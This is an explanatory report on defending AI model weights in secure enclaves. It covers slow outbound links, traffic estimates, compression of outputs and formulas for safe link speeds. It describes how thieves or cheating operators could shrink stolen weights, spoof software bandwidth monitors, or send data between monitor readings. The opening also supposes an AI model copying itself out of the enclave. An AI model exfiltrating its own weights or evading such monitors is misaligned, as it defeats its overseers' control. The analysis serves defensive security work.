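Some of the conditions matter less for the attackers that the SL5 draft considers. A state could use a model without safeguards and could spend millions of times more than $50. An AI model that tried to copy itself out would already have some access because it runs inside the enclave. Approving all code may not be enough either. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips lack ways to stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations to send out data.

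The speed of AI progress is another reason for caution. Only eight months passed between the first success on The Last Ones and the results on Zero Energy. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. A company planning an enclave opening in 2028 has to prepare for models that do not exist yet. It would be prudent to assume that an intruder will eventually control every computer inside, including any that sets a rate limit.

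### A test of bandwidth limits for AI agreements

Researchers have also studied bandwidth limits as a way to check whether a country or company is keeping an agreement not to train large new AI models. Training a model on many chips requires those chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but separate copies of a trained model can answer users' questions without communicating. Limiting the connections between groups of chips could therefore let a company serve customers while preventing it from training a large model.

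Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each group of chips would have to exchange about 100 GB per second to train DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, but only about 1 MB per second to answer questions with it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet connection. They trained small language models across the two servers and also ran models that generate text, images and video. A monitoring program on each server recorded the traffic, and they used the results to choose a limit of 1 MB per second (8 Mbit/s).

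| Activity | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB per second on average |
| Training with infrequent exchanges | Occasional peaks of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Generating text | About 10 KB per second on average |

In the second row, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains on its own and exchanges results with the other only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitoring still detected the training because each exchange caused a peak far above 1 MB per second.

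A hard cap would have been less effective than the alarm against this method. A cap of 1 MB per second would have made ordinary training of this small model impractical, because moving 10 TB at that rate takes almost four months. But it would have delayed the DiLoCo run by only about 28 hours, the time needed to move 100 GB. The alarm, however, depends on accurate reports from the monitoring program.

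That program ran on the servers of the company under inspection, which could alter the measurements before anyone else saw them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version of the mechanism "trivially spoofable" and write that an average developer could hide violations with little effort. The program also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a cheater could send data between readings. A second alarm would catch this only if the total exceeded 2 GB in an hour.

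The experiment supports the claim that a limit can separate two activities with very different data needs, at least for small models on four chips. It did not test whether the limit would survive an attack on the equipment that enforces it. In an international agreement, the company under inspection owns the computers and has administrator rights from the start. An intruder who takes over a weight enclave gains the same control, so a limit that relies on software being untampered with fails in both cases.

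Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe two other designs that would be harder to defeat. A 2026 prototype by Amodo puts the limit in data processing units, small computers that handle a server's network traffic separately from its main processor. An intruder would have to take over these computers as well, but they still run software that someone could change. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed a more physical design called a Fixed Set, a small group of closely connected chips that are hard to connect to others.

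A permanent limit between groups of chips makes it harder to load the model, a problem that a weight enclave can avoid. Each group has to load the model before it can answer questions, and in the experiment this exceeded the 1 MB per second limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts or sending the weights through a trusted server that is allowed to exceed the limit. Both are exceptions that an attacker might exploit. An enclave needs to slow only outgoing data, so its operators can bring in new data over a separate, fast one-way connection and keep the outbound limit in place at all times.

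## How much data legitimate work must send out

A fixed-rate link must be fast enough to carry the data that legitimate work sends out. This might include answers to the public, results for the company's own researchers, and the data that engineers need to keep the enclave running. AI companies rarely publish how much text leaves their data centres, so most estimates start from token counts or spending and could easily be several times too high or too low.

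### Answers to the public

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a blog post that accompanies *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, an average of 93 Mbit/s. The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. OpenRouter handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or 1 trillion a day. The post converts the daily figure to 500 GB, counts half of that as output, and multiplies by four, which is a guess at the ratio of OpenAI's output to that of all the models on OpenRouter.

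The post converts tokens to bytes incorrectly. At the 2 bytes per token it allows, a trillion tokens take 2 TB, so its method should give 4 TB a day. But output is probably less than half of the tokens, because the model processes the conversation and any attached documents again as input for each answer. A commenter on the post suggests 10 per cent, based on OpenRouter's numbers. That lowers the corrected estimate to 0.8 TB a day, so 1 TB was a reasonable round number for late 2025.

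The commenter also made estimates for individual companies. In October 2025, OpenAI was processing about 8.64 trillion tokens a day for customers who connect their own software to its models, not counting ChatGPT. If 10 per cent were output, that part of the business alone sent out 1.7 TB a day. Google processed about 500 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and about 1,000 trillion in July. If a tenth of the July tokens were output, Google sent out about 7 TB a day. The commenter guessed that this was spread over ten data centres, which gives about 700 GB a day each.

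The commenter then assumed that Google's traffic had kept doubling every two months, which would make it 16 times larger by March 2026, and settled on an estimate of 1 to 10 TB a day per data centre. Growth was slower. By August 2026, Google's products were processing about 107 trillion tokens a day, according to Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), a Chinese article on the difficulty of counting tokens. That is about three times the July 2025 rate. On the commenter's other assumptions, each data centre would now send out about 2.1 TB a day, still within the commenter's range.

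| Estimate, at 2 bytes per token | Output per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| One Google data centre, July 2025 | 0.7 TB | 65 Mbit/s |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s |
| OpenAI without ChatGPT, October 2025 | 1.7 TB | 160 Mbit/s |
| One Google data centre, August 2026 | 2.1 TB | 200 Mbit/s |
| Top of the commenter's range for one data centre | 10 TB | 926 Mbit/s |

Sending the tokens as text would double every figure. The token counts are also uncertain. Huxiu gives 180 trillion tokens a day for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but warns that broad and narrow counts for the same company can differ almost fourfold.

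The figure of 1 TB a day is probably too low for late 2026, based on a rough check against the number of users. ChatGPT had passed a billion users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users*. If 1 TB a day were divided equally among a billion users, each would get 1,000 characters, or less than 200 words. Many people don't use the service every day, but those who do often get more than that in a single answer.

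Spreading the traffic over ten data centres lets each use a slower link, but a thief who controls all ten can send a different tenth of the weights out of each.

### Output compared with the size of the model

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt asked how many tokens a model would process over its lifetime for each of its parameters. He started from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, and which recommend about 20 training tokens per parameter. He argued that a company's best model would probably process at most 10 or 100 times as many tokens for customers as it was trained on, because with heavier use the company would do better to spend more on training a better model.

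At the top of that range, the model would process 2,000 tokens per parameter. Many of these would be prompts, which don't have to be sent out. Greenblatt thought the true number might also be much lower, with the model generating roughly as many tokens as it has parameters.

He illustrated this with a calculation for GPT-6, then a distant prospect. He assumed that GPT-4's weights took up 1 TB and that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters, so GPT-6's weights would take up 100 TB. He then imagined that GPT-6 wrote a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens. The table shows how the size of those books in bytes depends on compression, and adds a 3 TB model for comparison.

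| Size of each token | Total for 8 billion books | Compared with a 100 TB model | Compared with a 3 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits (plain text) | 3,200 TB | 32 times larger | About 1,070 times larger |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | The same size | 33 times larger |
| 0.1 bits | 10 TB | A tenth of the size | 3.3 times larger |

Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits per token, which would let the company deliver all 8 billion books while sending out a tenth as much data as the model contains. He checked the number of books against a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 produced a tenth of those words and output grew tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would generate about 200 trillion tokens in six months, a quarter of the number in the books.

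Since then, output has grown faster than Greenblatt assumed, and model size more slowly. If a tenth of Google's 107 trillion daily tokens are output, its models generate more than 1,900 trillion tokens in six months, over twice as many as the imaginary books contain. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and according to the commenter on the compression post, Elon Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. At 8 bits per parameter, these models would take up about 3 to 6 TB. The last column of the table is therefore closer to current conditions than the one Greenblatt used.

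His estimate was for a company's most capable model. He expected the method to work less well for smaller, cheaper models, since companies train them to answer far more requests relative to their size.

### Peaks, images, audio and video

A link for a public service must be fast enough for peak traffic, so some of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. If the service averages 93 Mbit/s but peaks at three times that, the link needs about 280 Mbit/s. That is enough to carry 3 TB a day, but customers use only 1 TB. A thief could use the other 2 TB to send out weights without delaying customers' answers.

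Another commenter on the compression post pointed out that if a thief used the whole link for a day, every customer's request would fail during that time, and somebody would notice. How much a thief can take therefore depends on how much capacity the company keeps free for spikes in demand and how long it would let an obvious attack continue.

Research traffic can often wait, so its peaks matter less. Suppose researchers produce 10 GB of results in an eight-hour working day. Sending the results as they are produced would take 2.8 Mbit/s, but a link of just under 1 Mbit/s could deliver them all by the next morning.

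Delays rise steeply as a link fills up. In a simple mathematical model, messages arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and ρ is the share of the link's capacity in use. The average wait is then:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average time to send one message

A 4 KB message takes 32 milliseconds to cross a 1 Mbit/s link. If messages average that size, each waits another 32 milliseconds when the link is half full and almost 300 milliseconds when it is 90 per cent full. Few researchers would mind these delays, but a 1 GB file would occupy the link for 2.2 hours. Software inside the enclave would have to split the file into pieces and let short messages go between them.

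Token counts leave out finished images, audio and video, which are much larger than text. A 1 MB image takes as much capacity as 250,000 tokens, so 10 million such images a day would add 10 TB to a public service's daily traffic. Speech at 32 kbit/s takes about 300 times as much data as the text of the words spoken. Two viewers streaming video at 5 Mbit/s each would fill a 10 Mbit/s link.

A company can avoid sending out some of this data by sending instructions instead and producing the large file outside. The protected model could send out a script for a less sensitive program to read aloud, or the code and numbers for a chart. This doesn't work when the protected model itself must produce the image or video. The company would then need a much faster link or have to do without the feature.

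### A company's own researchers

The SL5 draft mainly covers internal use, so the users of an enclave that follows it would be researchers and their AI agents. Agents are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

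Dividing this sum by the price of an output token gives an upper bound on how much text the researcher's agents generate. If output tokens cost $10 per million and all the money goes on output, the researcher gets 240 million tokens a day, or 960 MB of text, which averages 89 kbit/s. At $30 per million tokens, the bound falls to 320 MB a day.

The true amount is smaller because input costs money too. The compression post gives an informal estimate that the models and agents used by about 20 people working on AI safety sent out about 5 GB a week and took in roughly 20 times as much. At that ratio, with input priced at $1 per million tokens, $2,400 would pay for 80 million output tokens, or 320 MB. The group's actual output was much lower, at 35 MB per person per day, or 0.7 GB a day in total.

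Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would underestimate the total, because a few people use far more than the rest. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported median usage of more than $600 a day per researcher in mid-August, and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, a common pattern when a few people account for much of a total, these figures imply a mean about six times the median. Six times the November median would be about $15,000 a day per researcher, or at most 6 GB of text. A group of 500 would generate up to 3 TB a day, as much as a large public service.

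One very heavy user can account for a large share of the data sent out. Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*, reports a volume that would be 400 GB a month if it were all output sent as text, or 19 GB if there were 20 input tokens for every output token.

Usage is also growing very fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the value of the researchers' usage at list prices. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* measures growth in output tokens, which is more directly relevant to a link. The median in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. If usage doubled every month, a link with ten times the capacity it needs would be full in a little over three months.

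Some teams send out too much data for a slow link to protect their weights, even when their traffic is modest. The compression post considers a group that runs a public model with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model for a particular purpose. An adapter might be only 100 MB. If the group sends out 1 GB a day, a link just fast enough for that traffic could carry the adapter out in 2.4 hours.

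### Operating the enclave

Greenblatt expected the remaining traffic, such as the commands that engineers type when they log in remotely, to be tiny. That is reasonable for typed commands, but the computers in an enclave also produce a lot of monitoring data. If 10,000 chips each report 100 measurements, such as temperature and memory use, every 10 seconds, the traffic is 6.4 Mbit/s at 8 bytes per measurement. A computer inside the enclave could reduce this to about 1 kbit/s by processing the measurements and sending out only 1,000 summary figures a minute.

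Logs can be just as large. A service that handles 10 million requests a day and records 1 KB about each one produces 10 GB of logs a day, or almost 1 Mbit/s. Sending out logs that contain the full text of every answer would double the service's outgoing traffic. Most logs therefore have to stay inside, where software can search them and send out alerts. The alerts are small, and a software limit can reserve capacity for them.

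Checkpoints are too large to send over a slow link. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run, from which engineers can resume after a failure. It contains the weights and, in a common set-up, about 12 bytes of working data per parameter. For a model with 3 trillion parameters, the working data alone is 36 TB, which would take 11 months to send at 10 Mbit/s. The company would want to keep checkpoints in the enclave anyway, because they include the weights.

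Training one model at several sites is the hardest case. In the usual method, each site calculates an update with one number for every parameter, and the sites average their updates. For a model of 3 trillion parameters, an update at 16 bits per number takes 6 TB, as much as the model itself at the same precision. A link that could carry one such update a day could also carry out the whole model in a day. DiLoCo, the method Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, makes the exchanges less frequent but does not by itself shrink them. Even if engineers compressed the updates to 1 per cent of their size, sending one a day would mean sending 60 GB, an average of 5.6 Mbit/s.

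In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores, some sites can generate the attempts while another does the training. The attempts are mostly text, so they are fairly small. But the training site must keep sending updated weights to the others, which is the transfer the link is meant to prevent.

Thiergart and colleagues list this among the main open questions in their SL5 draft. They are unsure whether anyone could secure a long-distance connection between enclaves against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they ask for evidence.

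### Keeping work inside the boundary

The simplest way to reduce outgoing traffic is to send only what recipients need. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and companies usually count it as output even when users never see it. If a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, sending only the answer cuts the traffic by 80 per cent. The public estimates based on token counts are too high to the extent that they include such reasoning.

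The same applies to discarded answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a program picks the best one. If N is 16 and the program runs inside the enclave, only a sixteenth of the text has to leave. Greenblatt recommends storing the rest for later inspection and having another AI check it. He notes that a later request may refer to the stored text, so the system has to give each piece an identifier that outside software can use.

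Heavy users can run their work in a data centre next to the one that holds the model. Greenblatt's adjoining data centre for researchers could also host outside customers, and he suggests subsidising those whose data mostly never needs to leave. The customer with 100 billion tokens a month would be an obvious candidate. However, the link from the model to the adjoining centre must still carry all of that customer's output. If that link is faster than the outer one, an intruder could quickly move the weights to the adjoining centre, which has more users and runs a wider range of software.

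People read only a tiny part of what agents write. At RAND's figure of 100 bits per second, a researcher could take in at most 360 KB during an eight-hour day, less than a thousandth of the 960 MB upper bound. Most of the rest is code and commands for other computers. In the SL5 draft, agents' experiments run outside the enclave, so this material would have to cross the link.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the protected model should send out only high-level plans, which would remove most of the outgoing data. When OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent traffic by purpose for its September report, planning accounted for a minimal share of the output tokens. Writing code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring experiments had grown notably by August. If weaker models outside the enclave did all that work, very little data would need to leave. But the company's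 best model would no longer write its code, which is one of the main things researchers use the model for.

### Compressing text with a weaker model

The company can compress whatever data still has to leave. Greenblatt proposes arithmetic coding, which represents a text in few bits if a model can predict it well. The company would keep copies of a weaker model, whose theft would not matter much, on both sides of the link. The copy inside would help compress the protected model's answers, and the copy outside would help restore them.

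Suppose the protected model's answer begins with the words "It is". The weaker model gives "The" a 50 per cent chance of being the first word, and "It" and "A" 25 per cent each. The encoder divides the numbers between 0 and 1 in the same proportions, so "The" gets the range from 0 to 0.5 and "It" gets 0.5 to 0.75. After "It", the weaker model gives "is" a 75 per cent chance and "was" 25 per cent. The encoder divides the range for "It" in those proportions, so "It is" gets 0.5 to 0.6875.

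The encoder then identifies this range with a binary number. All binary fractions that begin with 100 lie between 0.5 and 0.625, which is within the range, so the encoder sends the three bits 100. The decoder runs its own copy of the weaker model to get the same predictions, draws the same ranges and recovers the two words. Without compression, two token identifiers would take about 34 bits. If the answer had been "It was", to which the weaker model assigned a lower probability, the encoder would have needed four bits, 1011.

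For a long text, the total comes very close to:

number of bits = sum of log₂(1 ÷ q) over all tokens

Here, q is the probability that the weaker model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 99 per cent takes about 0.01 bits to send, one with 50 per cent takes 1 bit, and one with 1 per cent takes 6.6 bits. The protected model's answers therefore take fewer bits to send the better the weaker model predicts them.

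Greenblatt thought it plausible that this could compress text by a factor of 100, to about 0.1 bits per token, although he called himself "radically uncertain". At that average, the weaker model typically gives the right token a probability of about 93 per cent. To achieve this, he would train the weaker model to imitate the protected one, and the protected one to give short answers that the weaker one can predict.

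At such a low rate, the addresses and counters that networks attach to each message would take up more space than the text. Greenblatt suggests combining 128 requests into one message and sending it about every 10 tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, each message would contain about 128 bits of text and an identifier of 8 or 16 bits. The standard internet protocols add at least 320 bits to a message, so the company would have to write its own protocol.

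Fabien Roger's experiment in the post's appendix suggests that 0.1 bits per token would be hard to reach. He trained a larger model on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and then trained a smaller model to imitate its answers. The smaller model predicted new answers well enough to compress them to less than 1 bit per token. Larger pairs of models did better, but Greenblatt and Roger thought these pairs were unlikely to get below 0.1 bits without further measures, such as training the larger model to be predictable.

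Roger's test was also an easy case because the larger model always chose the most likely token, with no randomness. Many services sample randomly among likely tokens, and sending those choices takes extra bits unless both sides can reproduce them. To make them reproducible, Greenblatt would send a random seed into the enclave with each request, but he was not certain of the exact method.

### Results on real conversations

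*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes tests of arithmetic coding on a much larger scale. Roy Rinberg and four co-authors, two of them at Anthropic, sorted a million real conversations between people and chatbots into 50 topics. They trained an adapter for each of ten topics, such as programming or creative writing. The weaker model was Mistral-7B, a public model with about 7 billion parameters.

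| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Gzip, a common compression program | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 0.18 |
| With an adapter for the wrong topic | 0.13 |
| With an adapter chosen from the user's prompt | 0.10 |
| With the adapter for the right topic | 0.09 |

In practice, a company would let software choose the adapter from the user's prompt, since both sides already have the prompt and nothing extra has to cross the link. In the tests, the software picked the right topic only 55 per cent of the time, but wrong choices did little harm because even a wrong adapter had learned how chatbots usually write. The adapters helped most with programming, where the share fell from 0.28 to 0.10. This is encouraging for a research enclave because its agents mostly write code.

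These shares are fractions of a list of token identifiers, each about 15 bits long for Mistral-7B, not of the text itself. A share of 0.09 is therefore about 1.4 bits per token, or about 4 per cent of the size of plain text. This is well above Greenblatt's 0.1 bits and also above the result of Roger's easier test. For a service that sends out 1 TB of identifiers a day, a share of 0.09 reduces the average data rate from 93 Mbit/s to a little over 8 Mbit/s.

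The main technical obstacle is that both copies of the weaker model must calculate exactly the same probabilities. Different chips, or the same chip handling a different mix of requests, can round numbers slightly differently. In the example above, a small shift in a boundary could make the decoder produce "was" instead of "is". It would then base all later predictions on the wrong text, and the rest of the answer would be lost. Rinberg and his co-authors propose restarting the encoding after a fixed number of bits, so that an error damages only one block, but they call for more work before anyone relies on this.

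Compression helps against theft only if the company then installs a slower link, because an intruder who controls the enclave can bypass the encoder and send stolen weights in any form. Once it does, the company depends on the compression working every day.

### Shorter answers and yes-or-no questions

All of these methods restore the answer exactly, but most users need only a correct and useful answer. Rinberg and his co-authors asked Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, to solve competition mathematics problems and then rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter as long but contained fewer predictable phrases, which made each character harder to compress. The compressed size therefore fell only by about half, from 0.073 to 0.039 of the original size. Choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites reduced it to 0.034.

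This barely affected accuracy on the mathematics problems and on short programming tasks. The tests did not measure clarity or how well a solution teaches the reader. Some customers, particularly in fields such as medicine or law, would object to a shortened answer, and they might not know the company had replaced the original. Shorter answers might even be an advantage for researchers who want a result or working code.

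The third method resembles Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a smaller model outside the enclave, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether a step is correct. Opus replies from inside the enclave, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions needn't cross the link because a second copy of Haiku inside the enclave can produce the same ones from the same prompt. Only the ten replies leave, at one bit each. Full answers from Opus averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens, so ten bits are between 0.06% and 0.4% of their size.

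Rinberg and his co-authors measured how often this corrected Haiku on problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not. It did so on 23 to 72 per cent of those problems in easier sets and 7 to 38 per cent in harder ones. For comparison, they let Haiku answer its own questions, which transfers no information from Opus.

| Set of problems | Number of problems | Corrected with Opus's answers | Corrected with Haiku's own answers |
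|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 23% | 19% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 72% | 67% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 38% | 36% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 7% | 11% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 8% | 7% |

Most of the improvement came from making Haiku check its work, and the answers from Opus added only a few percentage points. On competition mathematics, Haiku did better without those answers. The highest rate, 72 per cent, is based on only 12 problems. Opus also had the correct solutions when it answered the questions, which it would not have for a real user's problem.

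The method often fails because Haiku generates the wrong questions. In one algebra problem, its questions covered every step of a solution whose starting point was wrong, and Opus confirmed each step. In programming tasks, its questions were about style and missed the bug. Raising the number of questions from 10 to 100 brought only small and inconsistent gains. Yes-or-no questions are also a poor way to convey a fact that the smaller model lacks, such as the first five decimal places of the square root of 17. Nobody has tested the method on open-ended work such as giving advice or reviewing code.

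For these reasons, the method is not ready for production, according to the compression post. By the post's calculation, a link for 1 TB of daily traffic could be slow enough to delay the theft of a 1 TB model by 250 days, but only if the method worked every time. When it fails, the enclave has to send a longer answer. If 30 per cent of answers take ten bits each and the other 70 per cent take 1,000, the average is 703 bits, so traffic falls by only about 30 per cent. The software inside the enclave would also have to recognise every failure, or the user would receive a wrong answer without knowing that a better one existed.

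### An estimate for a research enclave

The table combines the more dependable methods to estimate what a large research group might need. It starts with the 500 researchers whose agents generate at most 3 TB of text a day. It then assumes that two-thirds of their spending goes on input, that four-fifths of the output is reasoning or discarded drafts, and that the text compresses as well as programming conversations did, to 1.5 bits per token.

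| Step | Data to send per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| All spending buys output | 3 TB | 278 Mbit/s |
| Subtract spending on input | 1 TB | 93 Mbit/s |
| Keep reasoning and discarded drafts inside | 200 GB | 19 Mbit/s |
| Compress the rest | 9.4 GB | 0.9 Mbit/s |

The result is about 1/300 of the starting figure, and a group that sent out only plans and final results could go lower. But it leaves out images, logs and spare capacity for peaks, and it applies to one moment in a period of rapid growth. If the researchers' use of agents kept doubling every month, the compressed traffic would be back at 19 Mbit/s in less than five months.

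## How slow the link should be

A company can calculate the highest safe speed for its link from five quantities: the size of the weights, how much a thief can compress them, how much of the link the thief can use, how many enclaves hold the same model, and how long the weights must stay secret. The company knows the size of the weights and the number of enclaves but has to estimate the rest, and a wrong guess about compression can change the answer by a factor of ten or more. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues does not set a maximum speed, so each company would have to do this calculation.

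### The formula

Rearranging the formula for the exfiltration time and adding the other factors gives:

highest safe rate = 8 × S ÷ (86,400 × T × k × f × n)

S is the size of the weights in bytes, T is the number of days they must stay secret, and n is the number of enclaves that hold the model. The thief can shrink the file by a factor of k and use a fraction f of the link. The 8 converts bytes to bits, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

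Suppose a company wants to keep a 5 TB model secret for 90 days. In the simplest case, the thief sends the file as it is, uses the whole link and has only one enclave to steal from, so k, f and n are all 1. The file contains 40 trillion bits and 90 days contain 7.8 million seconds, so the link can run at no more than 5.1 Mbit/s, or about 56 GB a day.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Companies already compress their models, but only as far as they can while still running them quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights much further for the transfer, then repair the damage with some extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much a thief could gain this way. They compressed two small public models, restored them and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per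 cent.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues' main result is that the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The exam score also understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the restored model typically gave the correct next token a probability about a third lower than the original did.

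The 7-billion-parameter model lost more than nine points when compressed only sevenfold. But it received a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model, so the experiment does not show whether it was harder to compress or just needed more repair training.

Brown and colleagues suggest that much larger models may be easier to compress. They estimate that Llama-3-70B might shrink from 16 bits per parameter to 0.1, making it 160 times smaller. Their evidence is that the compressed weights stayed close to the originals on average. They did not fully test the restored model's abilities, and small errors in the weights can still spoil a model's answers.

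Two studies also give reason to doubt that compression keeps improving as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) tested storing a trained model's parameters in fewer bits. Larger models lost less performance when the amount of training text stayed the same, but models of any size lost more if they had trained on more text. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using Pythia, a family of research models. Brown and colleagues also used Pythia to show that larger models compress better, but its developers trained every size on the same amount of text. AI companies usually train larger models on more text, so a frontier model may be harder to compress than its size suggests.

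*BiSCo-LLM* (2026) reports that quantizing to 2 bits or fewer per parameter remains substantially harder than quantizing to 3 or 4. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that 1.58 bits, the information in a choice among three values, is the lowest workable precision. But this limit applies to the weights that a model runs with. A thief can send fewer bits and restore the weights to higher precision afterwards, as Brown and colleagues did at 1.15 bits.

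*Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) provides the best evidence for a very large model. It compares ways of shrinking Kimi-K2.5, which Moonshot released with most of its weights already at 4 bits. Removing half the experts kept 98 per cent of the model's average score on six standard tests, while storing all the experts at 2 bits kept 94 per cent. Either method roughly halves the file, to the equivalent of about 2 bits per original parameter. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, so they may not reveal damage to performance on harder work, such as long programming tasks.

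The factor of 16 in Brown and colleagues' main result is measured from 16-bit weights. If a company already stores its model at 4 bits per parameter, a thief can shrink it only by another factor of four before reaching 1 bit. The table shows how this changes the cap for a 5 TB file if the thief needs only 1 bit per parameter.

| How the company stores the 5 TB | Number of parameters | Further shrinking to 1 bit | Cap for 90 days |
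|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 2.5 trillion | 16-fold | 320 kbit/s |
| 8 bits per parameter | 5 trillion | 8-fold | 640 kbit/s |
| 4 bits per parameter | 10 trillion | 4-fold | 1.3 Mbit/s |

It is safer to estimate how many bits the thief needs for each parameter and multiply by the number of parameters than to rely on the file size. A company that relies on file size might convert its model from 4 bits per parameter to 16 and wrongly conclude that it can use a link four times faster because the file is four times larger.

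For a 5 TB file, further compression by a factor of 16 is a cautious assumption. At 8 bits per parameter, the thief would then need only half a bit for each, and Brown and colleagues' smaller model lost eight points at about that level. RAND advises assuming that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, which gives a similar result. Caution makes sense because the company may keep the link for years while compression methods improve.

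The company could also try to make its weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model this way, but it needed only 3 to 10 per cent more bits, which would raise a cap of 320 kbit/s to about 350 at best. They also tested a defence similar to Greenblatt's shuffling of the weights. They could easily undo the defence for one layer of a small model, but recovering a whole model was much harder. The defence might slow a thief down, but nobody has shown by how much, so the company should not choose a faster link because of it.

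### How much of the link a thief can use

A hard cap has to work even if the thief uses the entire link (f = 1), because an intruder who controls every computer in the enclave can hold back the legitimate traffic and send weights instead.

The link's speed should not depend on monitoring, because the physical limit is there for the case in which monitoring fails. If the company assumed that its monitoring would catch anyone who used more than a tenth of the link, it could set f to 0.1 and install a link ten times faster. But if the monitoring failed, the thief could use the whole link and finish in 9 days instead of 90.

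The calculation also has to use the full speed of the link, including the capacity that normally carries addresses and error checks. An intruder who writes the messages can put stolen data in some of those fields too.

### How many enclaves hold the model

If four enclaves hold the same model, an intruder could send a quarter of the weights from each. The cap of 320 kbit/s therefore applies to the four links together, which leaves 80 kbit/s for each. If the company mistakenly gave every enclave 320 kbit/s, the theft would take a little over three weeks.

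A backup enclave counts towards the total if it holds the weights, even if it serves no users. A spare cable also counts, unless only one of the two cables can carry data at a time.

Enclaves that hold different versions of one model add to each other's risk in this way, but enclaves that hold unrelated models do not. Companies often make a new version by training an existing model a little further, which changes most of the weights only slightly. A thief with most of the old version might need to send only the differences. The 100 MB adapters described earlier are an extreme example.

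### How long the weights must stay secret

The 90 days in the example are close to the 93-day gap Raschka measured between the best downloadable model and the best closed ones. If that gap stays the same, 90 days is long enough for a newly released model.

A model that the company uses only internally needs longer protection. Suppose its researchers use a model for six months before the company releases anything as good, and public models take another three months to catch up. The weights would then have to stay secret for about 270 days, which lowers the cap from 320 to 107 kbit/s. This matters for the SL5 draft, which is mainly about internal models. The period has to start on the first day the finished weights exist, since an intruder may already be inside.

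RAND's suggested limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year is stricter. For a 5 TB model, it allows 63 kbit/s, so a thief who shrank the file 16-fold would still need 15 months to send it out. The next table gives the cap for a 5 TB model in a single enclave under different assumptions.

| Time to keep the weights secret | No shrinking | 4-fold | 16-fold | 160-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
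| 90 days | 5.1 Mbit/s | 1.3 Mbit/s | 320 kbit/s | 32 kbit/s |
| 1 year | 1.3 Mbit/s | 320 kbit/s | 79 kbit/s | 7.9 kbit/s |
| 2 years | 630 kbit/s | 160 kbit/s | 40 kbit/s | 4 kbit/s |

The last column uses the compression factor that Brown and colleagues estimated for Llama-3-70B. If that factor held for a frontier model that the company stores at 16 bits, a link designed for 16-fold compression would protect the model for 9 days instead of 90.

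### What a 320 kbit/s link can carry

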